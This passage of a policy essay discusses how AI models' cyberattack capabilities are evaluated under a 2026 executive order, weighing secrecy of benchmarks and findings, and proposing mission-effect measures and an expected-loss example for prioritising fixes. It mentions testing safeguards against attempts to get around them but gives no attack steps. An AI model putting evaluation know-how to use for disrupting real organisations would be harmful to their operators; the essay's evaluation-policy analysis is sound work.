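The public order describes the process but doesn't explain how the NSA should define the threshold. It lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't require them to publish anything. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, and that the public won't get the usual chance to comment on the criteria. The government doesn't appear to have published the threshold, the tests or a list of covered models since then.

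### What secrecy costs

There are good reasons to keep some of these benchmarks and findings secret. Developers can't train a model on test questions they have never seen, so a classified benchmark should stay useful for longer. Mission findings are also more sensitive than flag counts. An enemy would learn almost nothing from "7 of 10 flags" on an invented network, but could use "a maintenance laptop can stop this ship's cooling for six hours" almost as an instruction for an attack.

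The more useful a finding is to the people responsible for a system, the less the public may learn from it. DOT&E sent a classified report on the Navy's new radar jammer before a September 2025 review of whether to start full production. The public version says that the jammer wasn't reliable enough for operational missions, but it leaves out the whole cyber assessment, so readers can't tell whether a cyberattack would stop the jammer or whether the reviewers considered that risk.

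Even unclassified findings have become harder to locate. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon called a measure to strengthen security. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, argued that the removal appears to break laws that require the Pentagon to publish such reports. The files were still on the website on August 17, and anyone who knew the addresses could open them. The security argument is therefore weak, because a foreign intelligence service could surely find files that a watchdog group found.

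Keeping results secret matters more for AI than for a single ship, because a model that can stop warehouses concerns every warehouse operator, while a ship's weakness mainly concerns the Navy. If only the NSA and the developer know the result, the medical wholesaler can't use it to decide between better backups and more monitoring.

Evaluators could publish a result while leaving out the organizations' names, the security flaws and the steps of the attack. For example, they could report that a model stopped dispatch for two to six hours at three of eight organizations, starting from an ordinary employee's account, with defenders present. If they used invented organizations, they could publish nearly everything, but readers would have less reason to believe the results apply to real ones.

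### Which finding each decision needs

No published study appears to have given the same decision makers both a task score and a mission effect for the same intrusions and compared their choices. Such a study would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could describe several intrusions to 300 officials and managers, and randomly assign each person to see the task scores, the mission effects or both. With 100 people in each group, a difference between 50% and 70% choosing to restrict a model would be clear. To judge which choices were better, the researchers would have to use simulated intrusions whose full consequences they already knew.

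Until someone does this, the best guide is to ask which finding could change the decision.

| Decision | Finding that would help most | What a task score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | Extra expected harm compared with the tools attackers already have | Shows whether the model is more skilled than those tools |
| Which safeguards to add | The same attacks with and without the safeguard, including attempts to get around it | Often enough to show whether a safeguard reduces skill |
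| Who gets access | How much harm each user could prevent with the model, and how likely misuse or theft is | Shows what the model could do for a user |
| What defenders should fix first | The mission effect and likelihood of each attack at that organization | Shows which attacks have become easier |

A comparison of task scores may be enough to decide whether to release a new model if it is clearly weaker than one that anybody can already download. The comparison is much less helpful for the first model to pass a dangerous level, because no model at that level has been released to learn from. In that case, a mission-based test can show whether the new skill leads to longer stoppages, at least at the organizations tested.

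The benefit of access depends on the user as much as on the model. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital with one IT employee may gain little from a list of 300 security flaws if nobody has time to fix them. Officials could compare the hours of lost service that the model prevents at a few such hospitals with the hours that spending the same money on staff or backups would prevent.

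Defenders can gain the most from mission findings, but they also need task scores. Suppose the wholesaler can fix only one of two weaknesses this month. Attackers have a 30% chance of using the first within a year, which would delay dispatch by half an hour, and a 5% chance of using the second, which would stop dispatch for 72 hours. The expected losses of dispatch time are 0.15 hours and 3.6 hours, so the wholesaler should fix the second weakness, even though attackers are six times as likely to use the first.

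If a new model made the second attack as easy as the first, the expected loss from the second would rise to 21.6 hours, and a repair that could have waited until next month would become urgent. The wholesaler would learn about the 72 hours from a mission-based test and about the new model's skill from a task score.

The order also creates a national clearinghouse to find software flaws and decide which ones to fix first. To do that, its staff would need to know which organizations use each piece of software, what work depends on it and how long that work could continue without it. They can't test every warehouse and hospital, but even rough answers from a few organizations in each industry would be a better basis for these decisions than the number of flaws a model can find.
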